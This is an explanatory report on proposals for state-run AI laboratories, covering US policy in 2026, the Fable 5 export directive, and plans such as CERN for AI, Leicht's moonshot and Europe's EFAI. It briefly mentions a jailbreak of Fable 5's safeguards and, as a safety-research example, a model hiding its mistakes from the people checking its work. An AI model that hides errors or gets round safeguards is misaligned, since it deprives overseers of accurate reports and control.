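# Government-run national laboratories for general-purpose AI: precedents, risks and governance

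## What would a government-run laboratory for general-purpose AI be?

A government-run laboratory for general-purpose AI is a proposed public research institution whose scientists would work only on AI models that can do a wide range of tasks. One country might run such a laboratory alone, or several might share one. In this report, "state laboratory" means either. The proposals draw on older public research institutions, above all CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and the American laboratories that grew out of the wartime atomic bomb programme. A state laboratory would enter a field in which wealthy private companies already build the most capable models.

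### Models, weights and compute

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting a contract, finding a bug in a program and explaining a blood test, whereas a chess program only plays chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Writers set the threshold for AGI at different levels, which matters because some proposals for a state laboratory concern existing models and others concern AGI.

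A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is far behind the frontier in 2026. To stay at the frontier, a laboratory would have to keep building new models, whereas a particle accelerator can serve physicists for decades.

A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. To train the model, the developer starts with random weights, feeds in a stretch of text, has the model predict what comes next, and slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The developer repeats the prediction and adjustment across trillions of fragments of text. In later stages, the developer rewards the model for solving problems or for answering in the way the developer wants. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model.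 Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, which lets them switch a model off.

Compute means the chips and computing time needed to train and run a model. A common rule of thumb is that a training run takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each text fragment. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion fragments, roughly the size of the largest model Meta released in 2024, therefore needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If each specialised chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16,000 chips would take about two months. Frontier runs have grown since then. A developer also needs a data centre with enough electricity, a huge stock of text and other data, and engineers with the rare skill of keeping thousands of chips working on one calculation.

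In the United States, the companies that do this include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Chinese developers are close enough behind to worry American officials. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described Chinese open-weight models that rivalled Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's strong models from that spring.

These companies do two kinds of research. Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, for example by developing a training method that lets a model finish a day-long programming job instead of an hour-long one. Safety research aims to make systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse, for example by testing whether a model hides its mistakes from the people who check its work. The two overlap. Training a model to follow instructions makes it easier to control and also more useful, so a government that founded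 a laboratory "for safety only" would still have to decide, project by project, what counts as safety research.

### What makes a laboratory the state's

Four features distinguish a state laboratory from a company with government customers: the state owns the laboratory and its models, employs the scientists, sets the research programme, and decides who may use the results. The plainest cases have all four, but mixed cases are common. A company that builds a model under a defence contract gives the state some rights to use it, but the company employs the staff and may keep the weights. A professor at a public university draws a public salary but chooses the research questions. Control of the research programme is probably the clearest sign of a state laboratory, because a government that cannot decide what the scientists work on is a funder or a customer.

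The state can arrange these features in three main legal forms.

A government department can have its own institute, as the American Department of Commerce does with the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The staff are public employees, the budget passes through the department, and the minister or secretary can redirect the work fairly quickly. The drawbacks of this control are civil-service pay and hiring rules and exposure to every change of government.

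The government owns or sponsors a contractor-operated laboratory, and a university, company or non-profit manages it under contract. The government agency sets the broad programme, but the scientists work for the contractor, which can therefore pay them outside the civil-service scales. The United States has a special legal category for this arrangement, the federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). An agency may sponsor one to meet a long-term research need that its own staff and ordinary contractors cannot meet as effectively. The centre gets unusual access to government data and facilities. In exchange, it must avoid conflicts of interest and may not compete with private firms for ordinary federal contracts.

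The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) names four such centres with experience in AI and cybersecurity, among them MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for income, and the Federation wants them to act as examiners, assessing how the government evaluates frontier models. A centre that trained frontier models itself might be hard to reconcile with the rule against competing, at least if it supplied agencies that could have bought a company's model instead.

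An intergovernmental organisation is a body that states set up by treaty and then own and fund together, as CERN's members do. It has its own legal identity, and its staff work for the organisation rather than for any single member. A council of member states approves the programme and the budget. No government can redirect the organisation alone, which reassures smaller members but tends to make it slow to set up and to change direction.

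### Degrees of state involvement

A separate laboratory is only one of the things a government can do about AI, and most of the others ask less of it.

| Degree of involvement | What the government does | What private developers keep |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Pays outside researchers, who run their own projects | Everything |
| Shared public compute | Buys chips and lends computing time to universities and small firms | Everything |
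| Testing of company models | Examines models for dangerous abilities, before or after release | Ownership, staff, programme and usually the decision to release |
| Soft nationalisation | Gains growing control over companies without taking ownership | Ownership, and a shrinking share of the decisions |
| Separate state laboratory | Builds models of its own | Their whole business, with a public institution beside it |
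| Full takeover | Takes ownership of the companies or of their AI divisions | Nothing at the frontier |

The order is a little misleading, because a separate state laboratory requires far more money and skill from a government than soft nationalisation does, yet leaves the companies freer. Governments can also combine steps, for instance by founding a laboratory while restricting its private rivals.

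Soft nationalisation has no founding moment, because the government increases its control over a private company one measure at a time. It might demand reports on large training runs, then require approval for them. It might also vet customers, station inspectors inside the company, or claim a seat on the board. Most of these measures have American precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. In 2008 the US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives, while private shareholders kept their shares.

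The reasons to expect this path rather than a full takeover are mostly practical. The companies are enormous. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relayed reports that Anthropic saw a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and that OpenAI was raising money at about $1.4 trillion. At Google and Meta, AI research is so intertwined with the rest of the business that a government could not easily separate it, and shareholders would fight a takeover in court. Officials also tend to credit competition between firms for the American lead. If inspections and restrictions meet the government's security aims, it seems to have little to gain from buying or seizing the companies. These reasons apply in ordinary times, and a bad enough emergency could outweigh them.

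### The middle of the scale: the United States in 2026

A government can move around the middle of this scale without founding a laboratory, as the United States did between June and October 2026.

President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to design a procedure that included classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, would then decide, after consulting other officials, which models scored high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer that chose to take part would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the two would select together. The order expressly creates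 no power to require a licence or clearance for new models.

According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, an earlier draft went further by proposing a 90-day window, and the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over worries about American competitiveness.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the order has no public definition of a covered frontier model and no criteria for trusted partners, and that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it. The last objection is slightly too strong, since the order has three departments design the tests together, but the NSA's director does make the final decision. The secrecy continued after officials had written the framework. Fortune (2026) reported in August, citing one unnamed source, that only a handful of companies attended the briefing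 and that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Smaller developers feared a market in which the government in effect approves the big companies' closed models.

By then the government had already shown that it had stronger tools than a voluntary procedure. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its most powerful public model, on 9 June. Three days later the company received an export control directive, an order under the laws that restrict what Americans may send or disclose to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not readily apply a nationality rule to a shared online service, so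 it disabled both models for everyone. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* reported that the directive was, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

The two sides disagree about why it happened. Anthropic understood that officials acted because they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards. The company replied that the technique had revealed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find, and that government testers had spent weeks probing Fable's safeguards before the launch. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said that Anthropic had not taken a request to fix problems seriously enough. Several of the outlet's sources added that the government had told the company to treat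 this release as the first test case for the June order. That would have been an odd test, because the order's 60 days had barely begun and the agencies had not yet produced the procedure.

The government backed down in stages. In late June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, he lifted all the controls. Axios noted that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed in return. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers. By then, both companies were pressing for a fixed review process to replace case-by-case decisions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic had said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear statute.

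Judged by the four features of a state laboratory, the American government had partial control of Fable 5. For 18 days it decided who could use the model, but it did not own the weights or choose what Anthropic researched next. This came close to soft nationalisation. The restriction worked because Anthropic controlled the servers that held the weights; nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Export law let officials stop people from using the model but gave them no way to have a different or safer one built, which a laboratory of their own would allow.

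In the autumn, policy moved back towards self-regulation. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for AI. The signatories accept "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Basu summarised it as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves, though the text allows for later laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

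Five days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes its first official meeting, on 15 October. The members adopted a charter, commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, and assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to the government. The Force's leaders told the companies that late notification "will not be tolerated", but no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting, so it is unclear what penalty companies would face. *CFR outlines priorities for White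 House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards.

None of these tasks involves training a model or hiring scientists to do so. The Force coordinates and collects reports, which places it somewhere between government testing and the mildest form of soft nationalisation. It could still recommend something larger. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the Force's own report is to determine what the federal government's responsibility for AI should be. The 120 days that began with the October meeting end in mid-February 2027.

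## Who has proposed one, and what for?

Many people have asked governments to go further than the Super Intelligence Force and build their own models. Most want a state laboratory to win a race, to avoid depending on foreign models, to make AI safer, or to serve the public. The purpose shapes the rest of the laboratory's design, especially who may use the results.

### To win a race

The best-known official proposal comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study relations with China. Its top recommendation in November 2024 was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI unusually strictly, as systems that "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

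The AI policy writer Dean Ball reprinted the recommendation in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*. Under it, Congress would authorise and fund broad multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would also give AI supplies a "DX rating", the top grade in the system that gives the government priority for industrial goods. Ball wrote that the government would then come first for every chip Nvidia sells, for space in American data centres, and for the electrical transformers to run them, though it could not seize anything.

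The commission did not say who would own the AGI or who could use it. The scientists would presumably remain company employees under the contracts, so the programme might resemble a very large defence purchase more than a laboratory.

Ball mainly complained that the commission gave almost no reasons for its proposal. As far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere else in nearly 800 pages, and he suspected that someone had added the idea to test reactions to it. He also thought the bomb was a poor comparison. General-purpose AI might be more like electricity, which every army needs but nobody would pursue through a Manhattan Project, and many of the military uses that the commission described, such as autonomous drones, probably do not need a large general-purpose model. He also doubted that America would win a race run by governments, leaving aside whether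 such a race would be safe. He quoted the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought that China could, if it chose to, build enormous data centres within about six months and fill them with all the chips it could buy.

One of Ball's doubts now looks mistaken. He expected the next generation of large models to disappoint, and asked whether anyone would need data centres costing $100 billion. The policy researcher Anton Leicht noted in *The Moonshot* (2026) that by June 2026 Anthropic was paying xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent a single cluster. Ball's practical questions remain more relevant. For instance, he asked whether the many foreigners at American AI companies could work on a national project, which the Fable 5 directive has since made a current issue.

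Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much fuller case a few months before the commission did. In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he forecast "some form of government AGI project" in the United States by 2027 or 2028. He insisted that this was mainly a prediction, though he plainly thought the project was the least bad option.

His main argument was about espionage. He thought China's intelligence services would do almost anything to copy the weights of a superintelligence, meaning an AI much smarter than people, and that no private company could stop them without state help in vetting staff and guarding data centres. He also argued that elected governments, not chief executives, should command what would at first be the most powerful military weapon. He added that a government project with a clear lead could put off a training run for three months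 if its safety tests looked ambiguous, while a company with rivals close behind might not dare to.

Aschenbrenner imagined a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government rather than an outright state takeover of the companies. The arrangement would resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and work with a trillion-dollar computing cluster. The government would reserve the military uses for itself. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies could sell civilian products, much as Boeing built bombers and later the 707 airliner. Close allies would share in the development, and other countries would receive peaceful benefits in return for giving up their own superintelligence projects. The plan assumes that a lead of months could decide a war and that the government could run such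 a project well, though Aschenbrenner was not confident in the government's ability to do so.

As of the end of 2026, Aschenbrenner has been right that security officials would step in, and roughly right about what would prompt them. He named autonomous hacking as one of the demonstrations that might frighten Washington, and the tests in the June order concern cyber operations. He has so far been wrong about the form their intervention would take. The companies have not merged, no research team has moved to a secure site, and the September accord leaves the companies to police themselves. Nor did the government treat allies as partners, since the Fable 5 directive shut out British and Japanese users along with everyone else. But his forecast runs until the end of 2028, and the Force has yet to report.

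### To avoid depending on foreign models

In countries other than the United States and China, the usual motive is fear of dependence. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that a country that relies on foreign frontier models risks having the supplier's government copy its data, degrade the service or cut it off, while a country that avoids them falls behind economically and militarily. The Fable 5 affair, a few months later, was a concrete example of the danger of relying on foreign models.

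Four proposals offer a way out, and they disagree mostly about how close to the frontier a public laboratory must get.

*CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposed a laboratory for the European Union with about 3,000 staff. The laboratory would buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" and house them on at most five campuses. It would cost an estimated €31.5 billion over three years, of which only €4.5 billion would go to staff.

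The laboratory's leaders would divide its computing time among three to ten research programmes that the American companies neglect, such as work on AI that provably stays within set limits, rather than try to beat those companies using the same methods. Staff could still train conventional large models, partly for the income. Participating governments and companies would share the benefits, perhaps as shareholders, and other firms could buy licences or online access. The laboratory would keep its most capable models under much tighter security.

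The plan assumes that trustworthy AI is an unsolved scientific problem and that companies will miss the solution because they copy one another. Juijn and colleagues admit that the plan might fail, in which case the Union could rent out the chips. Their own evidence slightly weakens the assumption about companies, because for two of the four neglected lines of research they suggest, the achievements they cite as examples come from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

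Abecassis and 28 co-authors, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, propose a wider membership made up of "bridge powers", countries with substantial talent, data and chips but not enough of each to stay at the frontier alone. These countries would pool their resources at a few core sites to train general models, and companies in each member country would build products on them. The founding members would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them.

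Abecassis and colleagues think such a partnership can reach the frontier, but they see benefits even if it falls short. A good model would give the members more leverage in negotiations even if an American one were better, and a failed attempt would still leave them with data sets and trained people. As evidence that success doesn't depend only on money, they cite China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier on smaller budgets. They also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure makes their case look stronger than it is, because it includes anyone who grew up elsewhere, however long they have lived in the United States, and a much-cited academic can't necessarily keep a huge training run going.

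*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a jointly backed "Public AI Company" instead of a laboratory. It argues that publicly funded laboratories keep producing models that hardly anyone uses, because their staff lack both the skills and the incentives to make a product. The new company would merge existing national efforts, including both firms such as Mistral and public research centres. The precedent is Airbus, which European governments formed from several struggling national manufacturers to compete with Boeing. The partners would train base models together and sell access through one online interface. Each country would have a "flag carrier" to adapt the models to its language and run them locally, as national airlines fly the planes that Airbus builds.

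The company would start small, with ten people, three months, about $150,000 worth of computing time and an open model built by someone else. It is a borderline case of a state laboratory, because governments would pay for it without choosing the research, and its managers would answer to customers rather than ministers. The plan also assumes that the company can attract customers. Tan and colleagues' own figures are discouraging, since Mistral's chatbot holds less than 4 per cent of the market in France, its home country. They hope that public services will buy early and that a distinctive product will attract other customers.

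They count "CERN for AI" plans among the research consortia with the wrong incentives. This is only partly fair to Juijn and colleagues, who do want to sell licences and access, although products come second in their plan.

Leicht wrote *The Moonshot* within days of the Fable 5 directive, and he thinks the other plans are far too small. His project would cost about $500 billion over four years. The European Union, Canada and Australia would start it. Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later, since he doubts they would risk their ties with Washington now. The coalition's treasuries would own most of a company organised like an American AI developer and led by a few star researchers.

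That company would use the methods that already work. Leicht thinks new research paradigms are unlikely to succeed, and that if a better one exists, a rich American laboratory will probably find it first. He budgets $275–300 billion for some 3 million advanced chips and their data centres, and $65 billion for staff. Another $80 billion would go on what he calls "a package of bribes", such as subsidies and local payments to keep voters from turning against the project. The first customers would be the coalition's governments and security-conscious firms, and those governments might have to push other companies to buy too.

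The proposal assumes that the best models provide a decisive advantage, that the United States cannot be trusted to supply them, and that it will still sell chips to a project meant to rival its own. To keep those sales going, the coalition would threaten to withhold the chipmaking machines and materials that American companies need.

Leicht argues that anything less ambitious is pointless, including a "fast-follower" laboratory that stays some months behind the frontier. If America withholds its best models, having the second-best would not protect the country, and its laboratory could no longer even study the models it is trying to imitate. If America keeps selling access, the country would do better to buy it than to build a follower.

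This is a good argument if access is all or nothing, but in the Fable 5 affair the ban was brief and Anthropic's older models stayed on sale. A decent second-best model would be useful during interruptions like that, and Leicht accepts that it would offer secure access and some bargaining power. His disagreement with Abecassis and colleagues therefore depends on how long and how complete a future cut-off would be, which nobody knows. Leicht offers his plan both as a blueprint and as a demonstration of what independence would really require, and predicts that in the real world "none of this will happen".

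### To make AI safer

Other proposals are motivated by the worry that companies will rush to build AI they cannot control. In *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond proposed that the American government force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind into a joint venture under the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. Officials and companies would then sort AI research into three tiers, modelled on the safety levels for biological laboratories.

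Green work, which includes nearly all products built on existing models, could continue freely. Orange work would include training a model somewhat stronger than GPT-4. Companies doing it would have to disclose their plans in confidence, accept outside audits and keep the weights closed. Companies could do red work, meaning the largest and riskiest training runs, only in government-owned data centres with no connection to outside networks. Academics would get access to large models to study their internal workings, and government agencies could train their own models on sensitive data.

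Hammond's proposed project has "safety" in its name, but it would do some of the most aggressive capability research in the world. The government would build models far more powerful than any company could justify commercially, including some it had reason to think were dangerous. It would then know what such models can do years before companies built them. If one turned out to be uncontrollable, officials would at least have solid grounds for shutting the field down.

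Hammond has to assume that an isolated data centre could contain such a model and that the state can outspend the industry. In 2023 he thought several billion dollars would be enough. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading computing cluster of 2026 alone would cost $5.7 billion, so staying years ahead has become much more expensive.

Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, sketched a voluntary and international alternative. Brundage used to advise OpenAI on preparing for AGI. In his plan, a small but growing group of countries and companies would go through four steps:

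1. They design chips and data centres so secure that even a leading intelligence service could not steal the weights.
2. They pool their safety research and agree on rules for building stronger models.
3. They combine computing power, engineers and trade secrets to build AI well beyond human level.
4. They spread the benefits around the world, largely through online access and weaker copies of the best model.

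The steps would overlap in practice, but the order matters to Brundage because a coalition that pooled its secrets before securing them might have them all stolen at once. He expects the combined project to get so far ahead that it could pause for safety without a reckless outsider catching up. He also argues on moral grounds that everybody should have a say in superhuman AI and a share of the gains, because it would endanger everybody. The project would be civilian, but he leaves open whether it would be a government agency, an international body or a non-profit.

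Brundage acknowledges problems with the plan. He does not know what to do about military AI, and wonders whether the project should allow some defensive work after all. He replies "It could be!" to the objection that the project would be a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. He thinks companies might join to escape harsher regulation or nationalisation, and poorer countries might join to get access to models they would otherwise lack. But he concedes that the United States and China have little or no trust in each other, and that a project without one of them would have a serious rival from the start. He also worries that putting the strongest AI in one place could concentrate power, so he would try to distribute decision-making more widely than the computing hardware.

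Brundage's proposal relies on a large lead, whereas two proposals from 2023 rely on a ban. Ian Hogarth, an investor who later chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, proposed one of them, which he called an "island", in the Financial Times that April. Researchers who wanted to build what he called "God-like" AI would have to work inside one extremely secure, disconnected facility, and governments would outlaw every other attempt. Companies could sell the results only after the builders had proved them safe.

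In October of that year, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium. Its member states would jointly support it, share the benefits, and enforce a worldwide moratorium on advanced AI development outside the consortium, exempting narrower systems. They chose not to address whether states would agree to the moratorium. But the plan depends on it, because a single capable developer outside the consortium would end its monopoly and restart the race.

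### To serve the public

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose that the US government take over existing laboratories, but only once investors have given up on them. They think this could happen because a frontier model loses most of its value within months, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are nearly as good. The companies might therefore never make lasting profits, even though many people would miss their products.

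Congress would then split each company in two. It would run the research side like a national laboratory, and local or regional owners would run the data centres under strict rules, as they do with water and electricity. The public scientists would earn civil-service salaries, train models only on properly licensed data, take no money from advertisers, and drop AGI as a goal.

Salaries are a weak point. Schneier and Sanders value the companies largely for their scientists and engineers, who could leave. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for nearly all federal workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times as much. Unless Google and Meta collapsed too, the staff might leave for competitors, and the government would be left with the buildings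 and old model weights. In any case, investors had not given up on either company by the autumn.

Others want the public to own part of the AI companies while those companies are still valuable. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that the public should own half of the large ones, and news reports describe early talks between Trump administration officials and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about federal shareholdings or profit-sharing. Adam Thierer cites both in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Schneier and Nathan Sanders mention proposals to put such shares in a sovereign wealth fund or to pay taxpayers a dividend.

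A government that owns shares in an AI company does not necessarily turn it into a state laboratory. With half the shares, the government could try to direct the research. But if it mainly wanted the dividends, it would have good reason to leave a profitable company alone, and perhaps to regulate it less strictly.

Thierer rejects all of these ideas, including both outright government takeover of a company and the purchase of a share in it, which he counts as a "soft" form of nationalisation. He sees a market as a process of discovery, in which many firms try many ideas because nobody knows in advance which will work. A government that part-owns the industry has to decide which firms and technical approaches to support, and Thierer expects those decisions to be political. He would use general regulation to deal with the risks of AI and broad taxes to deal with the wealth it creates.

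His argument is strongest against stakes in healthy companies. It is weaker against a separate public laboratory, which would add a competitor, though if subsidised, it might drive out private rivals. Schneier and Sanders would intervene only once companies were already failing in the market, when a consistent defender of markets would presumably let them fail.

Some scientists have a more modest aim, which is to get access to frontier AI. In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (2026), the Montreal mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos called for publicly funded frontier AI for academic researchers. He was responding to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. OpenAI had used an internal model that it described as significantly more capable than anything it sold. Other mathematicians could not have bought the same help.

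He has other complaints about leaving frontier AI to a few companies. Researchers type unpublished ideas into the companies' systems and need to be sure nobody can reuse them. Companies also like quick, spectacular results, which can hurt young scientists. Julia Stadlmann spent two years on a new record for gaps between prime numbers, the first improvement in over a decade, and AI-assisted efforts beat it within days.

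Under his plan, every researcher would have free basic access, through a chat window or software agents, and could apply for more computing time for large projects. He thinks Canada and the European Union could start it together. A public service could save a lot of money by running open-weight models, but it would lag behind the unreleased systems that prompted his complaint. To remove that inequality, the public system would have to match what the companies keep for themselves, which probably means training frontier models at public expense.

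### One name, several institutions

Koukoulopoulos notes that the CERN comparison is not new. Brundage wrote that he might stop using the term "CERN for AI" because it doesn't specify which countries would join, whether the institution would replace the companies or work alongside them, and how anyone would sell the results. At least five institutions now use the name or the comparison.

| Who makes the comparison | What they have in mind | Whom it would serve |
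|---|---|---|
| Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, in 2024 | A European AI Research Council that pools the Union's resources | European innovation |
| The European Commission, later | AI infrastructure, above all computing power | European researchers and companies |
| Juijn and colleagues | An EU laboratory with its own research programme and models | Member states, and firms that buy licences or access |
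| Brundage | A civilian project of many countries and companies that becomes the world's leading developer | Everyone, partly through weaker copies |
| Koukoulopoulos | A public AI service for science | Academic researchers |

These proposals differ enough that a minister who supports a "CERN for AI" may be agreeing to pay for a data centre while someone else in the same discussion means a project to build superhuman AI. Evidence that one version is affordable or safe is weak evidence about the others. The real CERN, whose members share expensive instruments for basic research, most resembles the science service and the shared computing. Brundage's project resembles it least, because it would build a product of enormous commercial and military value and would have to keep the weights secret.

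### A laboratory that only measures

The smallest proposal comes from the Federation of American Scientists, which wants the Department of Commerce to sponsor a National AI Laboratory, a new contractor-operated FFRDC. Its staff would develop reliable ways to measure what AI models can do, turn them into technical standards, look for security flaws in American and foreign models, and advise the department on export controls. They would not build frontier models. The department would be the main customer, but companies could use the standards, and the scientists could publish.

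The Federation reasons that researchers can learn a great deal from models that others have already trained. They would need millions of dollars' worth of computing a year and some small experimental models of their own, whereas building a large model can cost hundreds of millions. A pilot with a few dozen researchers might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of roughly $130 million. Leicht's project would spend about a thousand times as much each year.

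The Federation hopes that the freedom to publish would attract people whom salaries alone would not keep in industry. It also has to assume that the laboratory's scientists can access the most important models. They could easily get open-weight models, but would need the developer's cooperation to access a closed one, which the June order does not compel. The laboratory would also be slow to set up. Recent laboratories of this type have taken about 18 months from announcement to operation, which in 2026 is long enough for several generations of models to be released and replaced.

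## What have governments built so far?

As of December 2026, no government is known to run a laboratory that trains frontier models. Governments have instead paid universities, lent supercomputers to companies, and linked existing institutes into networks. A few have built respectable models, though these are some way behind the leading ones. The most ambitious Western laboratory, which seven European countries announced on 2 December, has not yet opened.

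### Europe's new laboratory

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is a project of Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission. The French presidency's press release, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes a research laboratory that will combine public computing capacity with private investment. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), it will be a non-profit, and private partners have promised €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion, which may include the value of the computing time, and says the laboratory is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

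The governments' main contribution seems to be chips. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news report, puts it at 100 million GPU-hours a year (a GPU-hour is one hour on one specialised AI chip). That equals about 11,400 chips running day and night. By the rule of thumb given earlier, Meta's largest model of 2024 needed about 25 million GPU-hours, so EFAI could do roughly four runs of that size each year if its researchers used the machines for nothing else. This would be plenty for testing new ideas, but frontier runs have grown a lot since 2024.

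The founders apparently want new ideas, as the same summary mentions research on untried architectures, such as models of the physical world. An architecture is the plan for how a model's parts connect, and nearly all leading language models use variations on one plan, the transformer. EFAI therefore follows Juijn and colleagues rather than Leicht, who favors existing methods.

EFAI is probably the Franco-German Frontier AI Initiative under a new name. France, Germany and the Commission planned to launch that project in the first quarter of 2026, according to CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, a commentary from the Centre for Future Generations. Like EFAI, it was to be a public-private non-profit, and it would hand its successes over to private investors once they were willing to take over. If the two are the same project, five more countries have joined and it launched at least eight months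 late. CFG estimated that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold each year, so it would have more than doubled during the delay.

CFG liked the non-profit form because it would free the researchers from pressure to release products quickly. But it wanted the founders to settle several matters before launch, including how to protect the research from spies and how to avoid making every decision by consensus. Who controls the research programme is just as important, because private partners are supplying most of the cash and may want a say in what the scientists work on or early use of the results. It is too soon to tell whether EFAI will be a state laboratory or a private one with generous public support.

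### Networks and supercomputers

The European Union's earlier programmes are less like laboratories. RAISE, which the Commission calls a virtual institute, has €107 million from Horizon Europe, the Union's research fund. CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research* describes it as a distributed network that brings together researchers and data to advance science with AI. RAISE has little to do with building general-purpose models.

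Much more money goes into machines. ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU plans to invest €10 billion in seven "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI. *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and its members buy supercomputers, are paying €388 million for a smaller machine, LUMI-AI in Finland. The French state-owned company Bull is building it, but the chips come from the American company AMD.

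The Commission has described some of these programmes as "akin to a CERN for AI", which annoys many of the scientists who campaigned for such a centre. Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, accuse the Commission of "playing with words". They say the gigafactories are a series of supercomputers and the "AI for Science" programme is largely a bundle of research grants. Neither has the features they credit for CERN's success, including a treaty, stable public funding, independence from industry and a single place where scientists meet.

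They are right about the two programmes they name. A computing centre does not recruit a research team or give it ten years to pursue an idea, and a grant programme leaves its scientists scattered. They wrote before EFAI's launch, and EFAI partly meets their objection because it is at least supposed to be a laboratory. It would still not meet their funding condition, since they want only public money, to keep private interests out of the decisions. It is less clear that excluding private money is worthwhile, because the seven governments would have needed to find another €800 million, and negotiating a treaty might have delayed them further.

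### A trillion weights on a shared machine

The EU's most concrete attempt at a large general-purpose model came out of a competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. The winner would train an open model with at least 400 billion parameters and receive up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, with two institutes of Fraunhofer, Germany's large applied research organisation, as partners (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The model must work in all 24 official EU languages.

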